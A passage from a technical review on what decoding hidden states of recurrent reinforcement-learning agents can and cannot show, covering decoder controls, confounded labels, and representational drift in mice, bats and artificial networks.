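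The structure of the task predicted many of the failures. In parity, each 1 flips the state and nothing resets it, so a single missed 1 makes every later state wrong. Allchin calls such machines permutation automata, because no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. In other machines, a symbol can merge states, and recent symbols are often enough to recover the current state. PPO agents failed to represent the state adequately in 86 of 103 new permutation automata and in 20 of 50 other new automata.

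An Invert rune flips the target, like a 1 in the parity task, while a new cue overwrites it. The T-maze results partly fit Allchin's pattern. Shchendrigin and colleagues' ordinary LSTM agents had a success rate of 1.00 in most of the mazes with repeated new cues, but averaged 0.84 with a single Invert rune and 0.78 with both an Invert rune and a rune that does nothing. These averages are close to the 80% that an agent would get by always turning opposite to the cue. However, the same type of agent reached 1.00 with SkipNext and Invert together, so flipping a target isn't always hard to learn.

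Allchin also found agents in which the state was decodable but reward stayed low. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, decoding accuracy was 62 percentage points above the baseline, but the agents earned only 41% of the best possible reward. For a similar task, Allchin edited the hidden activity of five agents along the decoded direction. The edit produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, and in two agents it did no better than a random edit. Agents with the same design, task and training method can therefore differ in whether they act on a variable that a decoder finds.

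Much of the earlier work on how one recurrent network handles many rules used supervised training. In networks trained this way on collections of short cognitive tasks, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that related tasks shared clusters of units. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such collections too and found shared dynamical motifs, which are reusable patterns in how activity changes over time, such as settling into a stable state to hold a memory. If reward-trained agents also reuse parts of their memory, a decoder fitted on one task might work on another. It might also decode an operation that several tasks share instead of the rule for one of them.

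However, findings from supervised networks may not carry over to agents. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of the same recurrent design on the same task, using supervised learning for some and reinforcement learning (PPO) for others. The task presented two noisy signals and a context cue indicating which one to judge. Both kinds of network could reach high accuracy. While a signal was present, activity in the supervised networks almost always settled to a fixed pattern, but in the reward-trained networks it often kept oscillating, especially when the signal was weak. A decoder fitted at one moment in the oscillation might fail at another, even though the network still held the same information.

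The reward-trained networks also developed two groups of units of about equal size, one for positive and one for negative evidence, while the groups in supervised networks were usually unequal. The two groups appeared when the reward-trained networks first performed above chance. A wider range of initial weights made oscillations more common in reward-trained networks but had little effect in supervised ones.

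Even two reward-based algorithms can organise a network differently. Halvagal and colleagues, whose maze agents were described earlier, found that DQN networks grouped locations by the symmetry of the task, while PPO networks grouped them by the best action. The researchers measured how much these groupings overlapped, since a large overlap would make the difference less meaningful. Of all pairs of locations, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Among the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which explains why DQN networks showed some similarity between locations with the same action. But only 5% of the pairs that shared an action were symmetric, so symmetry can't explain the grouping in PPO networks.

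In this maze, symmetric locations are equally far from the reward and have the same value. DQN learns values, which is probably why it groups these locations together. PPO also has a value head, but it shares a network with the policy head, and the policy's training signal seems to have dominated. The PPO agent's value estimates were less accurate than the DQN agent's. In both agents, the characteristic grouping appeared before performance peaked. The pattern also appeared in pole balancing and Pong, although the grouping by symmetry was weaker, particularly in Pong.

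The learning algorithm therefore affects which task variables are easy to decode. A linear decoder would probably recover the value of a location more easily from a network trained with DQN, and the next action more easily from one trained with PPO. Failing to decode a variable after one kind of training is only weak evidence that the same network would not represent it after another.

Halvagal and colleagues' networks had no memory, and their analysis assumes that each observation corresponds to one state, which is not true in a T-maze after the cue disappears. The result may still matter for recurrent agents, because ALER, the drone and the ForageWorld agents were trained with PPO. If PPO favours codes for the next action in these agents too, a distant goal could be hard to decode until it starts to affect the agent's actions. A direct test would be to train the same recurrent network on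 the rune maze with each algorithm and decode the required turn at every step of the corridor.

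## What decoding accuracy cannot establish

Even if a researcher ran that last experiment and could decode the required turn almost perfectly all along the corridor, the agent might still choose its turn by some other means. The decoder might also be using something that is only correlated with the required turn, or computing the turn itself from the cue and the runes. Better test data and baselines can rule out some of these possibilities, but ruling out others requires changing the agent's memory.

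### Information the policy doesn't use

Imagine a hidden state with two parts, $h = (p, g)$, where $g$ is an exact copy of the goal. The policy head computes its action scores from $p$ alone:

$$\text{scores} = W_p\,p + 0 \cdot g$$

Suppose the recurrent update also computes the next $p$ without using $g$. A linear decoder then recovers the goal from $h$ with 100% accuracy, but replacing $g$ with a different goal would never change an action. If $g$ instead influenced $p$ a few steps later through the update, the agent would be using $g$ even though the policy head gives it no weight.

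Real networks carry information that their task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A decoder still distinguished past from present in new sentences with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% for both, still above the 50% baseline.

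In a simpler experiment, the task depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. Decoders detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

A network's activations can even encode the right answer when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports one test in which a linear decoder recovered the correct answer from a language model's final layer on 73.9% of the trials where the model chose the wrong candidate. The decoder's accuracy on these trials was 37 times the chance rate.

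*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a variable can be decoded perfectly but doesn't affect the network's choice. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let a network give its two options the scores 0 and $Z - 2$. $Z$ can be read exactly from the second score, but that score is always below zero, so a network that takes the highest-scoring option always chooses the first. An agent that instead samples its actions from a softmax over the scores would take the second option 12% of the time when $Z$ is 0 and 27% when $Z$ is 1. Whether an agent uses a variable can therefore depend on how it picks its actions.

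To find out whether an agent needs a variable, the researcher has to lesion or swap its representation and observe the agent's behavior. A better decoder cannot answer this question. A partial check is to train a second agent on a version of the task where the variable is irrelevant, such as a T-maze that still shows a cue but always puts the reward on the left. If the cue is equally easy to decode from both agents, its presence in the first agent's memory is poor evidence that the agent needs it.

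### Labels that change together

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. On such levels, a decoder trained to locate "the goal" could score perfectly whether it decoded the position of the coin, the wall or the end of the level. These agents had no recurrent memory, but decoding from a recurrent hidden state would have the same ambiguity because it comes from the labels.

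Tests on altered levels distinguished the three possibilities. The agent's value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, its value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked on through it all 114 times. The policy and the value estimate had therefore come to rely on different proxies for the coin, so a single "goal" label would not describe both.

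Results from altered levels need a baseline measured on the same levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the route to the end. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was partly seeking coins.

A decoder can identify an agent's goal accurately by reading only the agent's heading. Suppose the goal is to the left or the right, and the agent heads towards it on 90% of time steps. A decoder that reads only the heading will be right on those steps and wrong on the rest, so its accuracy will be 90%. A decoder that reads the goal should be about equally accurate on both sets of steps, but its overall accuracy could be the same.

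A decoder that mixes the two variables is harder to detect. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, considers a score $s = T + \alpha N$, where $T$ is the target variable, $N$ is a nuisance variable that tends to accompany it, and both are 0 or 1. If $\alpha = 0.5$, cases with $T = 1$ score 1 or 1.5 and cases with $T = 0$ score 0 or 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them perfectly. Yet changing $N$ alone moves the score by 0.5. If a researcher used such a decoder to edit an agent's goal, the edit might also change the agent's heading.

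Klein measured this effect in two language models. In one test, decoders had to recover a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, and opinions of food and service matched in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then compared reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. Among decoders that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service in one model, and by 25% to 63% in the other. Across the study's four settings, more accurate decoders were sometimes more sensitive to the nuisance variable and sometimes less.

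Training data alone can create this problem. Reviewers write "I" and "my" about equally often in good and bad reviews, but when Klein selected training reviews in which first-person wording correlated with sentiment, the sentiment decoders picked up the wording as well. Balanced training data mostly removed the effect. When balanced data weren't available, choosing the decoder that did best on conflicting cases usually reduced it, with little loss of accuracy. Klein, who used only linear decoders and relied on language models to check most of the edited reviews, describes the conclusion as "narrower than 'probes are invalid'".

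Accuracy on conflicting cases isn't enough by itself, because a decoder that decoded the agent's heading and output the opposite would be right on every conflicting step. Researchers should also report accuracy on the agreeing cases.

Conflicting cases are easier to produce for an agent than for a rat or a text, because the researcher controls the simulator. The agent can start with its back to the goal, or face a wall that forces a detour. Such cases are best added after training, because changing the training levels to make the labels separable may produce an agent that behaves differently from the one the researcher meant to study. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* included randomly placed coins in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin.

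Some variables are hard to separate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes decoders that predict the value of a position from an agent's memory. The decoders probably rely on the number of squares the agent will step on, because that number almost fully determines the value.

### Signals that change slowly

A simple model shows how well an agent's current position can predict its future position without any plan. Suppose a coordinate $x$ has a correlation of 0.98 between successive steps and follows the simplest process with that property:

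$$x_{t+1} = 0.98\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

The correlation between $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$ is then $0.98^k$, and the best prediction from $x_t$ has an $R^2$ of $0.98^{2k}$. This $R^2$ is 0.67 after 10 steps, 0.13 after 50 and 0.02 after 100. The value at 50 steps could easily be mistaken for foresight if the baseline were zero. The stricter baseline suggested for ForageWorld, which predicts from the agent's true position and last few moves, guards against this mistake. It should also receive the current observation.

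Unrelated signals can also appear related if they change slowly. According to The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer made this point in 2021 by showing that 70% of neurons recorded in mouse brains correlated with cryptocurrency prices. The neural activity and the prices both drifted over the session, and any two drifting signals are likely to rise or fall together for a while.

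Testing on held-out data does not reliably prevent this error. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated sessions of 200 trials in which the activity of ten cells drifted independently of a behavioural variable. The variable either switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials or drifted continuously. The table gives the share of simulations in which the cells seemed to predict the variable on held-out trials.

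| Held-out trials | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Later than all training trials | 1% | 61% |

Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested on the last part of each episode in ForageWorld, which corresponds to the bottom row. The danger is smaller, though, when one decoder has to fit many long episodes.

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relation that holds across repeats of the experiment, rather than across moments within one session. A decoder that works on whole episodes held out from training meets this standard. The number of episodes matters more than the number of time steps. If a cue stays the same throughout an episode, 1,000 steps from that episode amount to one observation of the cue.

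Another test pairs the activity from each session with the behaviour from a different one. True pairs should give better predictions than mismatched pairs. The test needs at least five sessions to reach statistical significance, which are hard to collect from animals but easy to collect from a simulated agent. It also controls for trends that every episode shares, such as an agent always exploring first and foraging later, because these trends improve predictions equally for true and mismatched pairs. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* proposes the same comparison for neurons that seem to track the value of an action. In its examples, a neuron's correlation with the same day's values had to be well above the usual significance threshold to stand out from its correlations with other days' values.

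With a single long episode, a researcher can shift the hidden states in time relative to the labels. If the hidden states carry the variable, the unshifted pairing should predict best. Harris's version, which discards the ends of the recording, gave false positives in fewer than 3% of simulations. It requires at least one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time. A common shortcut is to move the end of the recording to the beginning, but this creates an artificial jump that makes the shifted data predict worse, so the unshifted pairing looks better than it should.

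Randomised variables allow the most reliable test. If the environment draws each cue at random, a researcher can draw thousands of alternative cue sequences by the same rule, refit the decoder to each, and see whether the true sequence is easier to decode than the alternatives. This doesn't work directly for variables that depend on the agent's choices, as most of its observations do. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extends the approach to experiments in which each stimulus depends on what the subject did before.

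### Decoders that do the work themselves

A flexible decoder can compute a variable that the network never computed. In Sokoban, for instance, the whole board is visible, so a powerful enough decoder could solve the puzzle itself and predict the agent's moves from any complete description of the board.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They decoded each word's part of speech from the activity of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a decoder can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

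| Decoder | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two decoders look equivalent on the real task, but the neural network could have done almost as well by memorising words. Simply shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because there would be no consistent rule to memorise and every decoder would fail on held-out data.

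For an agent in a grid of squares, a similar control would give each square a random label and train the decoder to predict the label of the square the agent is on. If this works nearly as well as decoding the goal, the goal decoder may have memorised which goal goes with which square. Time within an episode can provide the same kind of shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for it by shuffling labels only among hidden states from the same position in a sequence.

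The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the variable, and low selectivity as ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that the representation can't help with the random task. Its own decoding method scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection is a good one for navigation, because if a hidden state had one unit for each square, like a set of idealised place cells, a linear decoder could learn any labelling of the squares. Low selectivity would then reflect a precise code for position rather than an overly powerful decoder.

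Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps show how much of the decoding accuracy depends on what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained recurrent layers with random ones and could still decode parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes recent inputs into its hidden state, so a decoder can often recover the recent past from that state. The comparison is fair only if the untrained network receives the same observations as the trained agent, as it did in Wijmans and colleagues' study of blind agents.

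With these baselines, even a large decoder can give convincing results. Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, trained a recurrent network on first-person views from randomly generated mazes. A decoder with four hidden layers then predicted the maze's layout from the network's memory and the agent's position. In 9-by-9 mazes, it got 94.0% of the squares right. Always predicting the average layout scored 80.8%, and a network that saw only the current image scored 84.1%. The same decoder applied to an untrained recurrent network barely beat 80.8%, so the decoder alone could not account for the 94.0%. In 15-by-15 mazes, the trained network scored 80.5%, only 1.8 percentage points above the 78.7% scored by the network without memory.

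*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* instead keeps its decoders small. The smallest use 160 weights to predict which way the agent will push a box off a given square. On 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels, decoders that read the agent's memory did far better than decoders that received the raw board. This comparison doesn't always favour the hidden state. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for some combinations of model and layer, decoders of the language model's activity did no better than a decoder that used only the words of the input.

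### Failed decoders and missing labels

A linear decoder's failure is evidence only that the variable isn't available in a linear form. The linear decoders that Pasukonis and colleagues tried did poorly on the same memory from which the larger decoder recovered 94% of the maze. One reason is that the decoder had to combine the memory with the agent's position, which a linear decoder can't do. The earlier example of a turn that depends jointly on a cue and a rune poses a similar problem.

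Sometimes a decoder fails because its training went wrong. This happened to some of the decoders in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which tries to decode a language model's final answer from its activity before the model writes it. The paper warns against treating such failures as evidence that the information is absent. It also warns that high decoding accuracy doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

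A positive control makes a failure to decode a variable more informative. The researcher applies the same decoder to a network known to contain the variable, or adds an artificial signal to the network's hidden state and checks that the decoder finds it. For example, Allchin could not decode the parity task's hidden state from agents trained with A2C. After Allchin added a loss for predicting the true state, the same kind of decoder scored 28 percentage points above the baseline, so the decoder probably did not cause the earlier failure. An artificial signal is a weaker check, because the result depends on the signal's strength and direction, and the network may store the real variable differently.

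Decoders also find only the variables that someone thought to label. In the simulated electric fish, a decoder for the target's direction alone would have missed the code for the local electric field. Ravichander and colleagues point out that even a successful decoder shows only that the network contains something correlated with the label. The CoinRun researchers thought of the possibility that their agent was heading for a wall, so they could test it, but no one can list every possible explanation. Methods that need no labels, such as PCA or topological analysis, can suggest new candidates. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes reversing the procedure and reconstructing a network's activity from a set of labelled features. If the features can't reconstruct some of the activity, the set may be incomplete.

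### What decoding is good for

Decoding is still useful. Fitting a linear decoder to stored hidden states takes far less compute than training an agent, so a researcher can test dozens of variables in the time one careful intervention would take.

Decoding can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. An agent can't act on a remembered goal unless its memory contains the goal in some form. If several kinds of decoder fail to find the goal, and a positive control shows that they could have found it, the hypothesis becomes doubtful. For this reason, Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. Their conclusion is compatible with the warning in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, provided the researcher has checked that the decoder works.

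A decoder can show where to intervene. The Sokoban agent's memory has 2,048 numbers in each of its three layers, arranged in an 8-by-8 grid like the board. Decoders that read only the 32 numbers at one grid position predicted what would happen on the matching square almost as well as decoders that also read the eight surrounding positions. The researchers therefore had a specific place to edit, and the decoder's weights gave them a direction for the edit.

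### What a study should report

Readers can judge a decoding result if the researchers report:

- how they defined the variable, where its labels came from and how often each value occurs
- how many episodes and separately trained agents they used, and whether they held out whole episodes
- the decoder's type and size, and how they chose its settings
- the accuracy of the same kind of decoder when it receives only the current observation, the agent's position and its recent moves
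- the accuracy for an untrained network that receives the same observations, and for a control task or mismatched episodes
- separate scores for cases where the variable agrees and conflicts with likely stand-ins, such as heading, expected reward and elapsed time
- a positive control for any variable they failed to decode
- whether they changed the representation, and what the agent then did

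## Longitudinal evidence on codes that drift

A decoder can pass every check on that list and still fail a month later, because the code it reads may have changed. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift if the animal's behaviour has stayed the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance on it. If performance improves or gets worse, the change counts as learning or forgetting. The change also has to build up over time, so activity that varies with attention and then returns to its earlier pattern counts as noise.

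### Place cells over 45 days

In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) followed the same hippocampal cells for weeks, using microscopes that weighed less than two grams and were mounted on the heads of mice. The cells fluoresced when active. Four mice ran back and forth on an 84 cm track in ten sessions over 45 days, and the researchers tracked 515 to 1,040 cells in each mouse.

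About 31% of the cells were active in any one session, but only 2.8% were active in all ten. Of the cells with a place field in one session, about 25% also had one five days later, and about 15% did after 30 days. But when a cell had a field in both sessions, the field was nearly always in the same place. The median shift was 3.5 cm, while the median field was 24 cm wide.

A Bayesian decoder trained on one day could therefore still locate the mouse 30 days later. Its median error was roughly 7 to 13 cm, compared with less than 7 cm for most decoders tested on the day of training. This test was lenient because the decoder used only cells that had place fields on both days, whereas a brain region that receives hippocampal output has no advance information about which cells will keep their fields.

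The mice also had little to remember. They only had to run along a track, so their behaviour could not show whether their memory of it had changed.

### A month in a T-maze

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) used a task in which forgetting would have been obvious. Five mice ran through a virtual T-maze where white or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn. The next stretch of the maze looked the same on every trial. The mice had already learned the task and performed it almost perfectly for weeks.

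The researchers recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links what an animal senses to what it does. The task depends on this area, since silencing it in a separate group of mice reduced performance from about 85% correct to just above chance.

On a given day, 29% of active neurons predicted the trial type (white cue with one turn, or black cue with the other) better than chance. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. About 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship with the task and the mouse's movements over 10 to 20 days. The population as a whole changed much less. The share of informative neurons stayed similar, and a new decoder fitted each day performed about equally well across days.

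A decoder fitted once and never updated got worse over time but stayed above chance. It stayed above chance because neurons usually gained or lost a preference for one trial type, and only 4.7% reversed it. A neuron that loses its preference stops contributing evidence, while one that reverses contributes evidence for the wrong turn. Decoders that read more neurons also stayed more accurate over time.

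In this experiment, the stable neurons were informative mainly near the turn. Along most of the maze, the least stable neurons predicted the trial type better. Silencing the area during the first half of a trial badly impaired performance, while silencing it during the second half had no significant effect. A researcher who decoded only from the stable neurons might therefore discard the neurons that matter most for the mouse's performance.

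### Changed behaviour and imperfect measurement

If an animal gradually changes its route, its place cells will fire differently even if their place fields don't move. Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, used fruit bats because they repeat their flight paths very precisely. Of the 562 hippocampal neurons recorded in seven bats, 494 responded at consistent points along particular paths, and most of these kept their tuning over days and weeks.

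The correlation between a neuron's tuning on different days fell slightly, by about 0.02 per day. Tuning changed more on paths that the bats flew less consistently. The researchers then simulated neurons with fixed fields, using the bats' real flight paths, and found a similar decline.

Two of the bats also flew with the lights off. They favoured different paths in the dark, which made their hippocampal maps seem to rearrange. When Liberti and colleagues compared only paths that the bats flew in both conditions, tuning was as stable between light and dark as within either condition.

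Changed behaviour doesn't seem to explain all of the drift in mice. Driscoll and colleagues found that activity was more similar on trials where the mice behaved more similarly, but this effect was small compared with the change over weeks. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports an experiment in virtual reality, which gives researchers much tighter control over what a mouse senses. Place cells still drifted, and differences in behaviour or the sensory environment had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Liberti and colleagues acknowledge that bats may have a more stable code than mice.

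The recording method could also exaggerate drift. *Persistence of neuronal representations through time and damage* notes that electrode recordings had shown place fields lasting for days to weeks, while calcium imaging, the fluorescence method used in all these experiments, had shown drastic changes between days. The indicator in Ziv and colleagues' mice responded only weakly to single spikes, so a cell could fire and still look silent.

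Another possible error is mistaking one cell for its neighbour in a later session. Ziv and colleagues estimated that their alignment was accurate to within a micrometre, and the closest cells were at least six micrometres apart. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* reports very similar results from two ways of matching cells.

More recent evidence is harder to attribute to faulty measurement. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which sends input to the rest of the hippocampus. Drift in CA1 fell markedly, although the mice were in the same familiar virtual environments. Drift also occurred mostly around transitions between episodes instead of building up steadily during each one.

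Some long recordings mix drift with learning. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, imaged CA1 for up to 56 days and saw thousands of place fields form, disappear or persist. The mice also got better at the mazes over this period, so some of these changes count as learning by van der Veldt and colleagues' definition.

### What can change in an agent

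A trained agent's memory code doesn't drift between episodes if its weights are frozen. Given the same initial memory state, observations and previous actions, the agent computes the same hidden states in its thousandth episode as in its first.

The code may still appear to drift if the inputs change. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of 14 adults who viewed the same images in sessions spread over about three weeks. The participants gradually changed where they looked. The researchers darkened the parts of each image that a participant had looked at less, then gave the images to a vision network with fixed weights. The network's activity differed more when more sessions separated two viewings. The same could happen with a frozen agent if, for example, the researcher moves it to a different set of arenas.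 Researchers can rule this out by recording a set of observation and action sequences and feeding the same sequences to the agent's network each time.

The code can change while training continues. *SHARP* (2026) describes a recurrent network with 100 hidden units that learned to reconstruct its input sequences. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers ran the same test sequence through it. The hidden states kept changing without loss of accuracy. They changed less when the network updated its weights only if its error exceeded a threshold.

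Reward training can have a similar effect, although the evidence comes from a language model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked which of a fixed set of internal features were active before and after training. Of the features active at either time, 71.6% were active at both. Changes were largest in the layers closest to the output. The training was meant to change the model's behaviour, so this is better described as learning than as drift.

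Two agents trained from different random starting weights can also have different codes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several distinct internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same loss. The range of solutions may still be limited. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that only a handful of mechanisms produced the varied behaviour across networks.

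Within an episode, a network with frozen weights can change how it stores a variable. ALER's code for an old cue changed with elapsed time, and Kononov and colleagues' reward-trained networks often oscillated. These changes aren't drift, because they can recur in every episode.

### A rotated code

A small example shows how a decoder can fail even though the hidden state has lost no information. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which vary independently around zero with equal variance. The first entry is the agent's east–west position, and the decoder simply outputs that entry. Further training then rotates the code by an angle $\theta$, so the entries become

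$$h_1 = z_1\cos\theta - z_2\sin\theta, \qquad h_2 = z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta$$

The old decoder outputs $h_1$, which differs from the true position by $z_1(1-\cos\theta) + z_2\sin\theta$. Because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, the mean squared error, as a share of the variance of $z_1$, is

$$(1-\cos\theta)^2 + \sin^2\theta = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives $R^2 = 2\cos\theta - 1$. A refitted decoder can instead compute $h_1\cos\theta + h_2\sin\theta$, which equals $z_1$ exactly.

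| Rotation | $R^2$, old decoder | Correlation with true position, old decoder | $R^2$, refitted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At 60 degrees, the old decoder does no better by $R^2$ than always guessing the average, but its output still correlates with the true position. If both entries are normally distributed, it would also correctly identify whether the agent is east or west of the centre 67% of the time. Whether a drifting code looks unreadable or just harder to read can therefore depend on the score used.

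Whether drift changes the agent's behaviour depends on the agent's own readout. Suppose the policy head computes action scores by multiplying the hidden state by a weight matrix. If training rotates those weights along with the code, the scores and the behaviour stay the same. If the weights don't change, they no longer match the code, which is the same problem the old decoder has.

Drift in a real network is unlikely to be a pure rotation. A GRU applies its gates to each unit separately, so rotating its whole hidden state would usually change how the memory updates, even with adjusted weights. Rotation is still a reasonable first approximation for brains. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that earlier work found drift within single cortical regions to be consistent with orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections that preserve the distances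 between activity patterns.

### Why codes drift

One explanation for drift is that many sets of weights solve a task equally well, and continued learning moves the network among them. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows how inputs that a network has learned to ignore can cause this. In the simplest case, a one-layer network keeps the directions in which its inputs vary most and filters out the rest. An input that contains only ignored directions produces no output and no weight change, but one that also contains relevant directions slightly disturbs the weights. Learning corrects any disturbance that harms performance, but rotations of the code accumulate because every rotation works equally well.

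In Pashakhanloo's simulations, drift was faster when the ignored inputs varied more or had more dimensions. Random noise in the connections would produce a different pattern of drift, so recordings could in principle distinguish the two causes.

Reward can also drive drift. *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose place fields change in response to errors in predicting reward. The fields gathered near rewards and kept moving after behaviour had stabilised, as they do in rodents. The model adjusts the location, size and strength of each field directly, so it doesn't show that the hidden state of a recurrent agent would drift in the same way.

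Another proposal is that learning new things disturbs the codes for old ones. The animal evidence is mixed at best. Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice new cues. This increased change within a session but not the rate of drift across days. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv, in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, found that experience of new environments slowed drift in mice's code for a familiar one.

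### Learning 18 tasks in a row

In artificial networks, researchers can choose how new learning affects old memories. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained recurrent networks with 256 hidden units on 18 short cognitive tasks in sequence. The tasks came from Yang and colleagues' collection and included remembering a direction and comparing two stimuli. After each task, they presented the same held-out trials from the first task and recorded the hidden states.

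Networks trained only on the current task soon forgot the earlier ones. Other networks were trained with experience replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the training. Si and Qin don't present this training method as a model of replay in the hippocampus. With 300 stored trials per earlier task, accuracy was at least 0.95 for almost every task at almost every stage. The few exceptions were temporary, for example when the network had just learned to respond in the direction opposite to the one an earlier task required.

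The code for the first task changed anyway. The table gives the correlation between hidden states recorded 17 tasks apart, averaged over ten networks.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average activity over a trial | about 0.63 |
| Activity of all units throughout a trial | 0.59 |
| Each unit's time course within a trial | about 0.43 |

Each unit's average activity changed less than the timing of its activity. Hidden states from the same stage of a trial also remained more similar to each other than in the networks that forgot, so the code kept some of its temporal organisation. Si and Qin did not fit decoders, and these correlations don't measure how well an old decoder would perform, because that depends on whether the changes affect the particular directions it reads.

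They also tested the effect of preventing drift during training, but only in image-recognition networks, which learned 20 tasks of five image classes each. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, almost stopped the drift, but the networks then learned later tasks poorly. In a more direct test, they kept experience replay and added a penalty for moving the first task's activity away from its original pattern. A stronger penalty reduced drift without reducing accuracy on the first task, but accuracy on new tasks fell.

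This doesn't establish that drift itself helps learning, because the penalty may have restricted the network in other ways, and a different penalty might prevent drift with less harm to learning. Si and Qin could not run the comparison between training methods in recurrent networks because the alternatives to replay didn't learn the tasks reliably enough.

All of these networks learned from correct answers instead of reward. An agent's actions also determine what it observes, so further training could change both its code and the experiences the code represents. Repeating the experiment with agents trained by PPO, using the same recorded sequences at every checkpoint, would show how much of the result applies to them.

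### Refitting, alignment and geometry

The simplest remedy for drift is to refit the decoder at every checkpoint, which requires new labeled hidden states. A refitted decoder can show that the information is still present, but not that the agent's own readout still works. In the rotation example, a refitted decoder scores 1 at 60 degrees even if the policy head has not adapted and the agent has started to fail. Researchers should report the old decoder's score and the agent's performance alongside the refitted score.

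Alignment keeps the old decoder and translates the new code into the old one. Run the same input sequences through both versions of the network, and collect the hidden states in matrices $H_{\text{new}}$ and $H_{\text{old}}$ with matching rows. After subtracting each column's mean, find the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert H_{\text{new}}R - H_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives the answer:

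$$H_{\text{new}}^\top H_{\text{old}} = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top$$

In the rotation example, $R$ turns the code back by $\theta$, and the old decoder works again. This procedure needs matched inputs but no labels for the new hidden states. It can also overfit, since an orthogonal matrix for a 512-unit network has 130,816 free parameters, so researchers should test the alignment on episodes they didn't use to fit it.

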